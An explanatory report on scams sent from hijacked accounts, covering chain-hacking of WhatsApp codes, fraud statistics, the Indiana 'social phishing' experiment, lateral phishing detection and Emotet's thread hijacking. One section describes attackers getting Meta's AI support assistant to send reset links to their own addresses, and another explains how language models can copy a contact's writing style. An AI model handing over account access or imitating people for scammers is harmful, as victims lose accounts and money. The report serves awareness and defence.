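# Scams sent from a trusted contact's account, and the risk from AI trained on personal chat history

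## How scams from a known contact's account work

Account takeover means gaining the use of someone else's messaging, email or social media account, with or without locking the owner out. Criminals use such accounts to write to the owner's friends, relatives, colleagues and customers, who see a familiar name and often an old conversation above the new message. They ask these contacts to send money, share a login code or click a link. Security researchers call such deceptive messages phishing, or lateral phishing when they are sent from a hijacked account to people who know or work with its owner. *Switch to Passkeys*, by the UK's national fraud reporting service, Report Fraud, lists impersonation of trusted contacts among the most common themes in the account hacking reports the service receives.

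In one British case, scammers used a woman's Instagram account to ask a former colleague to share an offer of spare concert tickets, and the colleague agreed. The Guardian's *Oasis ticket scam* (2025) calls the account's owner Lauren Jones. Jones had come home from a gig to find repeated messages about verifying her LinkedIn, Vinted and Facebook accounts, because someone was trying to change the contact details on them. It was late, and she left the matter there. Within 24 hours, the intruders had also taken over her Instagram account and used it to offer her 600 followers four tickets for Oasis at Wembley Stadium, at a realistic price and in good English. They told buyers to pay into an account at the online bank Revolut, which they said belonged to the friend who had first bought the tickets. Her friends lost £1,400, and about 20 other people texted her to say they were about to pay. The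 scammers then demanded $100 from Jones for the return of the account, and three weeks later she still could not get into it.

### From one account to the next

In most of these scams, the attacker gains access to an account, looks through what it holds, messages its contacts, and gets a click, a code or a payment from some of them. A code or password can open another account, and the attacker then repeats the process with that account's contacts.

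The NCSC's *Week 45* (2023), a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a version that spreads from one WhatsApp account to the next. An attacker who already controls one account enters the phone number of one of its contacts on the WhatsApp login screen, and WhatsApp texts a six-digit code to that contact's phone. At almost the same moment, the contact receives a message from the hijacked account in which the attacker, posing as its owner, claims to have made a mistake and to need the code urgently. Forwarding the code is easy and seems kind, but it gives the attacker control of the contact's own account. Action Fraud, the forerunner of Report Fraud, called this "on-platform chain hacking" in a warning that Durham Police republished.

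How much of the owner's chat history an attacker can read depends on how they got into the account. In the Swiss case, according to the NCSC, the attacker gets the contacts but not the earlier messages, because WhatsApp keeps those on the phones that sent or received them. On Instagram, anyone who logs in can read the account's direct messages. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told The Guardian that scammers can look back through old messages to see whether the owner signs off with a kiss or an emoji, and copy it. *Как мошенники обманывают в переписке под видом друзей* (Худикова, 2026), a report for the Russian state broadcaster, describes a similar warning from St Petersburg police in August 2026 that the chat looks natural because the scammers carry on from a real message history. An attacker who wants to imitate the owner by machine but cannot open the old conversations has little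 of the owner's private writing to work from.

The first message is often bland. The Jamaica Gleaner's *WHATSAPP WEB OF DECEPTION* (2026) quotes openings made up of a greeting, a polite inquiry and "can you do me a favour?" The actual request follows once the contact replies. InternetUA's *Шахраї зламали Instagram жительки Житомирщини* (2026) reports that scammers hacked the Instagram account of a 24-year-old woman in Ukraine's Zhytomyr region and asked her clients to lend money for a few hours. Two clients sent a total of almost 20,000 hryvnias, according to the article.

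### Ways into an account

Owners often never learn how the attacker got in. Jones suspected a phishing message or an insecure public wifi network, but did not know. The main routes are these:

- The owner shares a login code. Besides the request from a friend, Ramsey, in *How to spot a WhatsApp scam*, a guide for the consumer organisation Which?, describes a caller who poses as a fellow member of a WhatsApp group and promises a passcode for a group video call. The passcode is really the login code for the victim's account.
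- The attacker has the password. Many people use one password on several sites, so criminals try details stolen from one site on many others, a practice known as credential stuffing. They also guess passwords, or show a false notice that the user has been logged out of Facebook and must enter the password again.
- The owner opens a malicious file. AsiaOne's *Woman's Whatsapp account hacked, sends friends $1,000 loan requests without her knowledge* (2026) concerns an accounts assistant in Singapore who reportedly opened a compressed file from a supplier she knew. More than ten of her contacts then received requests for $1,000 each.
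- The owner approves a linked device, an extra computer or browser that can read and send messages from the same account, after a trick such as a request to vote for someone in a contest.
- The company's own customer support lets the attacker in.

Two-factor authentication blocks several of these routes. It requires a second proof of identity besides the password or first code, such as a PIN the owner has chosen or a code from the owner's phone. Which?'s *'A hacker scammed my friends on Instagram with fake Oasis tickets'* describes a second Instagram user, Jonny, whose account was used to sell the same kind of fake tickets to at least two people. Meta, which owns Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, said he had not turned on two-factor authentication.

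### Meta's support assistant

The last route on the list became much easier to use in the spring of 2026. In March, Meta had announced an AI support assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users "resolve account problems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). The assistant was meant to help people who could not log in by having a password reset link sent to their email address. Attackers requested the link for someone else's account and gave their own email address, and the system sent it there.

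The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list the breach as occurring on 17 April, being discovered on 31 May and affecting 20,225 people. That number is an upper limit because, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*, Meta counted every account without two-factor authentication whose password someone had reset through the tool and then probably used. Some of the people who reset the passwords may have been the rightful owners.

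Sources disagree about how much two-factor authentication helped. Tangermann wrote on 1 June that changing the email address let the attackers complete the two-factor step. But Meta wrote in its *INCIDENT NOTIFICATION* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, that after a reset an intruder could log in only if the owner had not enabled the second factor. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the attackers who published the method on Telegram also said that it failed against every account with a second factor, and even a code sent by text message would probably have been enough. Meta and the attackers had no reason to support each other's story, so their version is better supported.

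AI's role in the episode is also debatable. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told KrebsOnSecurity that support chatbots are as open to being persuaded and tricked as human staff, and that he expected many more such attacks. In its letter, Meta instead blames a separate piece of code that failed to compare the address in the request with the address on file. If Meta is right, the attackers did not need to persuade the chatbot, and an ordinary web form with the same missing check would have let them in too. Goldin's wider concern applies either way, because a company that lets a chatbot start a password reset depends entirely on the checks behind it.

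Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it identified the abuse and cancelled the reset links the tool had already produced. It required a security check on the affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. Meta planned to keep the tool off until it had repaired the address check, and began reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms. However, The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that takeovers were still happening a day after Meta had declared the problem solved.

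Reporters mostly described vandalism and resale. The intruders posted pro-Iranian images on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force, and seized short account names that allegedly sell for high prices. The same access could also be used to scam an account owner's friends. Whittaker (2026) notes in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that the intruders had access to direct messages. Meta told the authorities that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had viewed.

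### "Hi Mum" and the five things a recipient can check

Some scammers pose as a friend or relative without access to that person's account. In the "Hi Mum" scam, a text addressed to "mum" or "dad" arrives from an unknown number. *Scam alert* (2024), from Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, describes a sender who claims to have lost or broken their phone and asks for a reply on a new number or in another app. Scammers can also copy a profile by putting a real person's name and photograph on a new account.

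Agarwal, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *‘Hey mum, I dropped my phone down the toilet’*, studied the scam by replying to scammers while posing as the parent. A British mobile network gave them access to 3,402 opening texts, and they got into conversation with the scammer in 711 cases. Over three months the scammers asked them for more than £577,000 and named 582 different mule accounts, which are bank accounts whose holders pass on stolen money. The scammers relied mainly on the parent's kindness and on distraction, and to a lesser extent on time pressure. In a sample exchange the parent supplies the name by asking "Is that you, John?", and the scammer, who knows nothing about the family, says yes. Two messages later "John" says he cannot get into his bank account and needs £1,765 paid at once.

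The researchers estimate that British victims lose at least £2.3 million a year in this way, so a scam can work with almost no knowledge of the person it imitates. A scammer using a hijacked account starts from a much stronger position. Someone who gets a message from a friend can check five things: the account it came from, the existing conversation, the writing style, their shared knowledge, and the request itself. The table compares what three kinds of scammer can offer on each.

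| What the recipient can check | New number ("Hi Mum") | Hijacked account, attacker cannot read old messages | Hijacked account, attacker can read old messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account | Unknown number | Genuine | Genuine |
| The existing conversation | None | Still on the recipient's screen | On the screen, and the attacker can refer to it |
| The writing style | Guesswork | Guesswork | Open to copying |
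| Shared knowledge | Only what the recipient gives away | Mostly what the recipient gives away | Whatever the two have written to each other |
| The request | Open to doubt | Open to doubt | Open to doubt, but easier to make plausible |

An attacker who takes over an account passes the first two checks at once, and people make these checks without thinking. The recipient's phone still shows the old conversation above the new message, which helps even an attacker who has never seen that conversation. An experiment at Indiana University found that a friend's name alone makes people far more likely to fall for a phishing message.

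The other three take some effort. Ramsey suggests that families agree on a password, or ask a question that only the real person could answer. That works against a stranger, and also against an intruder who can read the chat history, as long as the answer is not in it. The recipient can also judge the sender by the request, but a well-chosen request arouses little suspicion. The offer of tickets suited Jones, who had just been to Glastonbury, and even her sister believed it. She remarked that the scammers had not "started advertising bitcoin". The fit may have been luck. Chris Ainsley, head of fraud risk management at the bank Santander, had seen the same kind of ticket offer on a Facebook account unused since 2011, and Moore thought the criminals broke into as many accounts as they could.

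Writing style is the hardest of the five to assess from cases like this one. Jones believed the scammers had impersonated her very well, and one friend thought they had been having a good catch-up with her. The friends who moved the conversation to WhatsApp or text messages soon found out that there were no tickets. The scammers may have studied how she wrote. But it is just as possible that her friends saw her name and photograph and never thought about the style, in which case a better imitation would have added little.

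### Language models, imitation and tailoring

The question has become more pressing because software can now copy a person's way of writing. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is in a given text. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and computing again. The probabilities depend on numbers inside the model, often many billions of them. Developers set these numbers by training the model on a vast body of text, adjusting them little by little so that the words that actually came next receive higher probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to follow instructions.

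Two common ways to make a model write like a particular person are fine-tuning and prompting with samples. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller set of examples, in this case the person's messages. This makes the replies the person really sent more probable, so the model tends towards their spelling, usual message length and sign-offs without instructions to do so. Prompting with samples does not change the model itself. The user includes some of the person's messages in the instructions and asks for more in the same style. The effect lasts only while the samples remain in the text the model is working from.

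Prompting is easier for a criminal than fine-tuning because it takes only a handful of messages and an ordinary chatbot. Fine-tuning requires a larger store of messages, a model that the user can train further, and some technical skill. Moore gives an example simpler than either, in which a scammer tells an AI tool to end every message with a smiley face. He was describing what criminals can do, and The Guardian did not report that Jones's scammers had used AI.

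Both methods are used for sender imitation, which means writing as a particular person would, so that the message seems to come from them. Recipient tailoring means fitting a message to facts about the person who receives it, whoever the sender seems to be. An email from an unknown conference organiser that mentions the recipient's latest article is tailored, but it doesn't imitate anyone. If all 600 followers receive an identical loan request ending with Jones's usual kiss, the message imitates her without being tailored to any of them.

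Imitating the account's owner requires samples of the owner's writing, while tailoring a message requires facts about the recipient, many of which are on public profiles. A private chat history contains both, because it includes messages from both people. Experiments on AI-written phishing, however, have often tested tailored messages from senders the recipient did not know. Even a high click rate (the share of recipients who clicked the link) in such a test doesn't show how many more people would click if the message also convincingly imitated a friend.

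## What official figures show about the scale of the fraud

No official source reports how much people lose to scams sent from a friend's or colleague's hijacked account. Police forces and consumer agencies publish figures for several broader or related categories. Only the Singapore police count victims of this fraud separately, and their count covers only WhatsApp and does not include losses.

The newest figures come from the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), the British police statistics in The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases*, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), and consumer reports to the US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2026). The FBI report covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

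| Source and period | What it counts | Cases or reports | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Police Force, January–June 2026 | Scams on contacts of hijacked WhatsApp accounts | 391 | Not given |
| Singapore Police Force, January–June 2026 | All impersonation of acquaintances on social media and messaging apps, including the 391 | 587 | S$3.9 million |
| The Record, UK, year to March 2026 | Hacked email, social media and other online accounts | 44,355 | £6.3 million |
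| FBI, 2025 | Takeover of financial accounts | About 4,700 | $359.7 million |
| FBI, 2025 | Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| FBI, 2025 | Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million |
| FBI, 2025 | Complaints of any type that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million |
| FTC, 2025 | Imposters of every kind | More than 1 million | $3.5 billion |

### Loan requests from hijacked WhatsApp accounts

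In the 391 Singapore cases, scammers used hijacked WhatsApp accounts to ask the owners' contacts for money, giving reasons such as an emergency or a problem with a bank transfer. Some asked for more after receiving the first payment. Victims typically discovered the scam when they checked with the account's real owner.

The police give a loss figure, S$3.9 million, only for the wider category of scams in which someone poses as a friend, relative or colleague on social media or in a messaging app. This category includes people who gave away a login code as well as people who sent money. A single case involving cryptocurrency accounted for about S$2.1 million of the loss, and the other 586 cases averaged about S$3,100 each. If the WhatsApp cases were typical of those 586, they cost victims roughly S$1.2 million in six months, or S$3.3 million if the very large case was among them. Either amount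 would be less than 1% of the S$410.6 million that people in Singapore reported losing to all scams in that half-year.

The count leaves out hijacked accounts on other services. A loan request from a stolen Telegram or Facebook account would fall among the remaining 196 cases, alongside requests from copied profiles. Fake tickets sold from a hijacked account might not be in the category, because the police count e-commerce scams in a separate, much larger one.

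Social media impersonation cases in Singapore rose by 48% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, although scams as a whole fell. Over the same period, "fake friend call" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a friend, fell from 1,052 cases to 353. They had already dropped from 4,179 in 2024 to 1,551 in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. Scammers may be moving from unknown numbers to hijacked accounts, but the police do not draw that conclusion. Singapore's phone companies also blocked more than 70 million suspected scam calls in the first half of 2026, which could have reduced fake friend calls regardless of any shift to hijacked accounts.

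### Hacked accounts and missing losses

The British figure counts reports of hacked accounts. The Northern Times' *Warning issued about social media and email account hacking after reports jump* (2025) gives 22,530 reports of hacked social media and email accounts in 2023 and 35,434 in 2024. The 44,355 reports for the year to March 2026 are nearly twice the 2023 number, but they also cover other online accounts.

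Only 2,325 victims, about one for every 20 reports, said they had lost money. They lost £6.3 million in total, up from £1.2 million the year before, and there were ten times as many of them. But the City of London Police, who compile the statistics, say much of the increase comes from a change in reporting. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud during the year and asks victims for more information. According to The Record, 92% of the hacking reports with a financial loss date from the second half of the year, when the new system was coming in.

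The average loss per victim also fell by half, from about £5,300 to £2,700, which is consistent with the old system having missed many smaller losses. If the second half of the year is the better guide, a full year under the new system would record about 4,300 victims who lost money and, at the same average loss, a total of £11 million to £12 million. This is a rough projection from six months of data, but it shows how much the official total depends on the reporting form.

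Even a perfect form would miss much of what the account owner's contacts lose. The owner may report the hack without knowing who paid, and a contact who paid may report a fraud without knowing that the account was hacked. The police record the contact's loss as fraud rather than hacking. According to DIGIT, fraudsters usually make money from a hijacked account by promoting fake tickets or cryptocurrency schemes in its owner's name. The £1,400 that Lauren Jones's friends lost on Oasis tickets would therefore probably count as ticket fraud, if they reported it. The £3.2 billion that Report Fraud recorded for fraud in 2025–26 includes losses of this kind but does not show them separately.

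Many victims never report the fraud. Lois Greisman of the FTC says in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* that reported fraud losses are only a fraction of the real ones. No source gives a reporting rate for scams sent from hijacked accounts, and one can't be calculated from the general figures. For example, a presentation by Report Fraud (2026) gives figures of 4.1 million fraud incidents in 2024 and 48,314 cyber crimes in 2024–25. Dividing one by the other wouldn't produce a reporting rate, because the first covers frauds of every kind and the second covers reports of crimes such as hacking and malware.

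### One loss under several headings

The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) defines "account takeover" as unauthorised access to an online bank, payroll or health savings account. The criminal poses as the bank, gets into the account and wires the money out, whereas in a scam sent from a friend's account, the victim usually makes the payment. The $359.7 million in the table therefore comes almost entirely from a different kind of crime.

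That figure is also uncertain. By November 2025, the FBI had counted more than 5,100 such complaints since January, with losses above $262 million. Its annual report gives a higher loss for the whole year but only about 4,700 complaints. The report says that crime types and losses can change as investigations proceed, but it does not explain the lower complaint count.

The FTC's $3.5 billion is too broad in a different way, because it covers strangers posing as a bank, a government office, a romantic partner or a relative, whether or not they have hijacked anyone's account. Agostino (2026), in *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year*, notes that most of the reports involved no loss, and that $1 billion went to people impersonating businesses and $920 million to people impersonating the government. That leaves about $1.6 billion for all other imposters. The total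 can also rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with friends and relatives. For example, reports of government imposters rose by 40% in 2025, which the FTC attributes partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls.

Suppose someone in the United States hijacks an Instagram account, sells one of the owner's friends a fake ticket and persuades another to lend money. Under the FBI's definitions, the owner's complaint would probably count as a personal data breach. The first friend's complaint fits "non-payment/non-delivery", which covers goods that never arrive. The second friend's fits confidence and romance fraud, which also covers family relationships and friendships. If the second friend also reported the loan to the FTC, it could be counted as an imposter scam and included in the total for scams that began on social media, which the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media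 eight times higher* (2026) compares with 2020. None of these categories would show that the messages came from the owner's real account.

Adding the FTC and FBI totals together would also count some losses twice. The FTC's database includes reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, so the same loss can appear in both totals. The FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type, but the account's owner and a friend can file separate complaints about the same incident, and the FBI removes duplicated losses only where it can.

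The largest sums may come from email between companies. In business email compromise, a scammer poses as a supplier, customer or manager and gets an employee to send a payment to the wrong bank account. Some scammers write from a hijacked mailbox, while others use a forged or similar-looking address. The FBI and the Singapore police both count the two methods in the same category. In Singapore, 262 cases cost S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, nearly 15 times the loss from all social media impersonation, in fewer than half as many cases. Nobody has published the share of losses that followed messages from a real contact's mailbox, but if it were even a tenth of the $3.05 billion in annual losses reported by the FBI, it would be about $300 million a year.

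### The $893 million for AI-related crime

The FBI's 2025 report lists $893,346,472 in losses from AI-related complaints, which accounted for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The FBI uses "AI related" as a descriptor, an extra label for tracking, rather than as a crime type. A complaint qualifies if its information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The definition does not require evidence that the criminal used AI, or that the victim would have kept the money without it. Read literally, it would also cover someone who invested in a fake AI company, even if the scammers didn't use AI.

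The label also misses cases, because victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI. The FBI reports that investment complaints mentioning AI came to $632 million, out of more than $8 billion for all investment fraud, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the comparison does not establish it, because the gap would be just as wide if most of the fraudsters had used no AI.

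Investment fraud accounts for about 70% of the AI-related total. The FBI describes chatbots that hold thousands of conversations at once, and fake videos of celebrities or company bosses recommending an investment. These videos imitate people the victim has heard of but usually does not know personally.

Imitation of a known contact would mostly fall under two much smaller headings:

- **Business email compromise.** 135 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $30 million, about 1% of all losses in this category. The FBI mentions emails written by chatbots to sound like a company's chief executive, but also cloned voices, and does not separate the two.
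- **Confidence and romance fraud.** 626 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $19 million. More than $5 million of this went to "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice sounds like a relative in trouble. The FBI's other example is a fake profile with a chatbot's script, where the victim has never met the person.

Together these make up less than 6% of the $893 million, and an unknown share of them involves voices or invented people. The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete, covering about $799 million of the losses and about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints. Two tables give different losses for complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency, $659 million in one and $742 million in the other.

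British victims are also identifying AI as a factor more often. The City of London Police (2026) counted 956 such reports in 2025–26, up from 193 the year before, and losses in these reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud was again the largest group, and victims commonly described AI-generated videos of public figures.

Both countries' figures depend on what victims notice or suspect. A fake video of a celebrity can look wrong, and the victim may later read a warning about it. A short loan request in a friend's usual style gives the recipient far fewer clues, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Official statistics could therefore miss almost all written imitation even if it were common, but they provide no evidence that it is.

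## The Indiana University experiment on phishing from a friend's name

Official figures count people who reported a scam, not those who received one and ignored it, so they cannot show how much a familiar name raises a scam's success rate. In April 2005, Tom Jagatic and Nathaniel Johnson, two graduate students at Indiana University, tested this with Markus Jakobsson and Filippo Menczer by sending students the same message under either a friend's name or a stranger's. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) reports that 72% of the students who saw a friend's name gave away their university password, compared with 16% of those who saw a stranger's.

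### How the experiment worked

The researchers first ran a program that read public pages on social networking sites and recorded who was friends with whom. They needed only standard tools to build a database of tens of thousands of relationships. They then matched the names against the university's address book to limit the targets to Indiana students. Because they wanted typical phishing victims rather than students in general, they chose targets aged 18 to 24 according to how much they had published about themselves.

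The researchers then sent emails with the friend's address forged as the sender, which did not require access to the friend's account. *Phishing Studies* (Schneier, 2007) gives the text as "hey, check this out!", followed by a link. The link appeared to lead to a university site but opened a page at an unrelated web address, which asked for the student's university username and password. The comparison group received the same message from an invented person with a university email address.

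An attack counted as successful only if the student clicked the link and entered a valid username and password. The researchers checked these details against the university's login system and did not store the passwords. This measure is stricter than a click rate because some people click a link but don't enter their details.

A preprint of the paper, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005), gives the group sizes. Of the 487 students who got a message in a friend's name, 349 entered a valid password (71.7%), compared with 15 of the 94 who got one from a stranger (16.0%). The first rate is about 4.5 times the second, but the comparison group was small, and a rough calculation from these numbers puts the true ratio between about three and seven.

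In a third test, the researchers meant to send students a message that a friend was forwarding from a group of friends. Because of a programming error, each student instead received a message addressed to someone else, which the student appeared to have written originally. Still, 139 of 260 students (53%) entered their passwords. The three groups total 841 people, but the paper reports that 921 received phishing messages and does not explain the difference.

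### Who entered a password, and when

All the messages arrived within three minutes on a Thursday afternoon, and 70% of the successful logins came in the first 12 hours. Students who entered a valid password saw a false notice that the server was overloaded and that they should try again later. Many did, and some entered their details more than 80 times.

Women entered a valid password more often than men (77% to 65%). Men were more likely to do so if the message seemed to come from a woman (68%) than from another man (53%). Women did so almost equally often whether the message seemed to come from a man (78%) or a woman (76%), though Jagatic and colleagues write that women also responded more to the opposite sex. Their statistical test showed no significant difference between year groups, although they describe younger students as slightly more vulnerable.

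A student's field of study mattered more. Among science students, 77 of the 96 who got a message that appeared to come from a friend gave their password, while none of the 17 who got one from a stranger did. Only 36% of technology students fell for the message that appeared to come from a friend.

### The dispute over consent

None of the students had agreed to take part. US federal rules let an ethics committee waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the participants' rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable without it, and the researchers explain the study to participants afterwards. The university's committee granted the waiver after a full review. Its chair, the psychologist Peter Finn, said in the Indiana Daily Student's *'Phishing' experiment attracts national debate about ethics of study* (2005) that the committee had expected some people to be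 upset but thought they would learn a great deal.

On the Sunday, the researchers emailed an explanation to the participants, who included 810 people whose addresses they had forged. According to slides by Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, the project's blog had 65 posts the next day and 440 when the researchers closed it two days later. Some people who posted wanted the researchers fired or prosecuted, and many believed someone had broken into their email accounts. People whose names the researchers had used heard about the messages from friends and feared their computers had a virus. The Indiana Daily Student reported that the researchers had not warned the university's computer support service, where some students could not get the help they wanted.

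Nobody on the blog admitted entering a password, although several hundred students had. Jagatic and colleagues conclude that surveys may severely underestimate how often phishing succeeds. The same reluctance could reduce reports to the police.

It is unclear how many participants objected. The support centre received 30 complaints, and seven people asked the researchers to exclude them. Jagatic and colleagues describe most of the blog posts as supportive, while *Anticipating Experimental Risks Using Surveys* (Schechter and Bravo-Lillo, 2014) describes them as mostly negative. The posts were anonymous, and some came from outsiders who had followed a link from the technology site Slashdot, so counting them would not have measured the students' opinion.

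Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014), in *Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern*, surveyed 3,539 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about the experiment's design. They focused on the 2,102 who had not heard of Facebook's experiment on its users' moods, which was in the news at the time. Of these, 60% would have let the phishing experiment go ahead, more than half of them "with caution", and 29% said the researchers should not be allowed to proceed. Forty-five percent would not want someone they cared about to be included. The description did not mention that the students had not consented, so disapproval of the real experiment might have been higher.

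Later researchers have looked for a compromise. Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017), in *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, recruited students for a survey of their internet habits and told them about the phishing test only afterwards, so the students had agreed to take part in a study but not to be tested in this way.

### How much the friend's name explains

The Indiana message offered only one of the five things a recipient can check, a familiar sender, and that was forged. Everyone received the same four words, which did not continue an earlier conversation, copy the friend's style or mention anything the friend and recipient had in common. The large difference between the groups therefore came from the friend's name.

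Of the students whose email appeared to come from a friend, 28% did not enter a password, and some of them may never have opened it. Perfectly imitating each friend's style could therefore have raised the success rate from 72% to at most 100%, a factor of 1.4, whereas using the friend's name had already multiplied it by 4.5.

Imitating the friend more closely would probably help more in a scam that asks for money. Students were used to typing their password into university pages, and the researchers needed only one message to get it. A person who is asked to lend $1,000 is more likely to hesitate and reply with questions, and the scammer then has to sound like the friend for longer. The Indiana experiment did not test such conversations.

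The exact rates may not apply to other people or to the present. The recipients were students who had published a lot about themselves, and in 2005 they had less experience of phishing than people have now. The researchers acknowledge that the stranger's university address may have made the comparison message more convincing than ordinary phishing. If so, the experiment understates the advantage of using a friend's name over a completely unknown sender's.

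Jagatic and colleagues mention a test at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades from a fictitious colonel. That figure counts clicks rather than passwords, but it suggests that rank and a relevant subject, like a friend's name, can make a message very persuasive.

Benenson and colleagues found that a stranger can sometimes pass for an acquaintance. In January 2014 they sent 1,255 people, nearly all students in Germany, a link to supposed photos of a New Year's Eve party. The senders were invented people with common German names. On Facebook, 119 of 280 recipients clicked (42.5%), compared with 194 of 975 by email (20%). Of the 117 people who later said they had clicked, 34% gave curiosity as a reason, and 16% thought they might know the sender. One had met several new people at New Year and assumed the sender was one of them.

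The gap between Facebook and email is less dependable. In an earlier study by the same group, 56% clicked by email and only 38% on Facebook. Neither study used a real friend's name, so neither updates the Indiana comparison. A closer match is an experiment described in Colorado State University's *Research identifies social media phishing vulnerabilities*, in which people on a mock social network engaged more with phishing links from accounts they found likeable, though liking an account is not the same as already being friends with its owner.

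### Phishing from real hijacked accounts

In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) studied how criminals used genuine work accounts. Working with the security company Barracuda Networks, they examined 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations between April and October 2018. They found that 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations had sent phishing messages to about 101,000 people. They had chosen 23 of the 92 organisations because these had already reported such attacks. Of the other 69, chosen at random, ten (14%) had at least one attack in the seven months.

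To estimate how often one takeover led to another, the researchers looked for employees who received a phishing message from a colleague and then sent a closely related one themselves, usually within two days. By this measure, 17 of the 154 hijacked accounts (11%) led to at least 23 further takeovers. The median rate was one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted, apparently counting only the attackers who succeeded. Across all the attackers, the rate was about one in 1,800.

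These rates are far below Indiana's 72%, but they include an employee who entered a password only if the attacker then used that employee's account for more phishing. Many recipients also had no personal tie to the sender. In 63 cases the attacker wrote mostly to people with no close connection to the account or its organisation, and in 39 cases to colleagues across the whole organisation. Only 44 attackers wrote to a large share of the account owner's recent contacts. A colleague's name probably has less effect than a friend's if the recipient has never dealt with that colleague.

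*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes an account takeover incident at one large organisation. It affected only seven accounts but took more than 2,000 hours of staff time and cost an estimated $73,500.

Most of the attackers in the 2018 data made little use of the mailboxes they had broken into. Only 13 of 180 incidents (7%) had a subject specific to the recipient or the organisation, such as a company's 25th anniversary in the correct year, and only three addressed the recipient by name. Most messages mentioned a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account, and the messages together used only 444 different common English words.

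Attackers sent reassurances, such as "Yes, have you checked it yet?", from 27 of the 107 hijacked accounts that received replies. In 30 cases, the attacker quickly deleted the phishing messages or the replies to them so that the account's owner would not notice.

Ho and colleagues suggest that generic messages may have worked well enough that tailoring them was not worth the time. Language models have since made tailoring much quicker, so the 7% figure may be out of date. It may also have been too low in 2018, because mass mailings are easier to find than a careful message to two or three people.

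### A detector that ignores writing style

Ho and colleagues also built a program to detect phishing from hijacked accounts. It counts an email's recipients and measures how unusual that group is by comparing it with the recipients of every email that employees sent in the previous month. For each comparison, it divides the number of addresses the two lists share by the number that appear on either. It also checks for common phishing phrases and for links to rarely visited sites. A random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees, then classifies the email.

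In the test period, the program found 96 of 110 known incidents (87%), including 49 that nobody had reported. It raised 316 false alarms in 87 million emails, or fewer than four per million. Because real attacks are rare, false alarms still outnumbered correct alarms by about three to one.

An earlier system, IdentityMailer, compared each email with its sender's usual style and habits. According to Ho and colleagues, it wrongly flagged between 1% and 10% of legitimate messages, far too many for an organisation that sends tens of thousands a day. Their own program relies mainly on the links and the number of recipients, so a better imitation of the account's owner would do little to help an attacker avoid detection.

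The program would probably miss a request for money without a link, and an attacker could also evade it by writing to only a few people. Ho and colleagues point out that such small attacks might not be profitable, because so few recipients fall for each attack. But they could become profitable if imitation or tailoring raised the success rate enough.

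## Emotet and Water Saci, malware that messages a victim's contacts

Most of the attackers in Ho and colleagues' 2018 data had broken into a whole mailbox but still sent generic messages. Reading someone's old email takes a person hours, but a program can copy it in minutes. In October 2018, just as that data ends, researchers reported that a criminal program called Emotet had begun copying months of email from the computers it infected. From 2019, its operators used the copies for thread hijacking, inserting malicious replies into real, stolen email conversations. The malware in Water Saci, a Brazilian campaign that began in 2025, sends one file to everyone on a victim's WhatsApp contact list without using earlier chats.

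### How Emotet used stolen email

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a banking trojan, a program that looks harmless but steals bank details once installed. By 2018 its operators mostly used it to install other malware. Typically, an email attachment downloaded Emotet, which then downloaded the final program. Emotet already collected addresses from victims' contact lists, and spammers could use such lists to make a message seem to come from someone the recipient knew.

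Grooten (2018), in *Emotet trojan starts stealing full emails from infected machines*, reported that a new component copied the text and subject line of every email the victim had sent or received in the past 180 days and uploaded the copies to the operators. Grooten expected the operators to resend old emails with the link or attachment replaced. Grooten thought this would get few extra messages past spam filters, but that those that arrived would look very legitimate: "I certainly wouldn't always notice that an email had been sent before."

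Kryptos Logic's *Emotet scales use of stolen email content for context-aware phishing* describes a more convincing use of the stolen text, which the operators had found by April 2019. If the subject line of a stolen email contained "RE:", which marks a reply, Emotet's system wrote to the people in that exchange. The new message carried a malicious link or, from 11 April, an infected document, and the earlier emails appeared below it as in an ordinary reply. These replies went mainly to the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan. A second wave, aimed at Mexico and South America, did not use stolen conversations.

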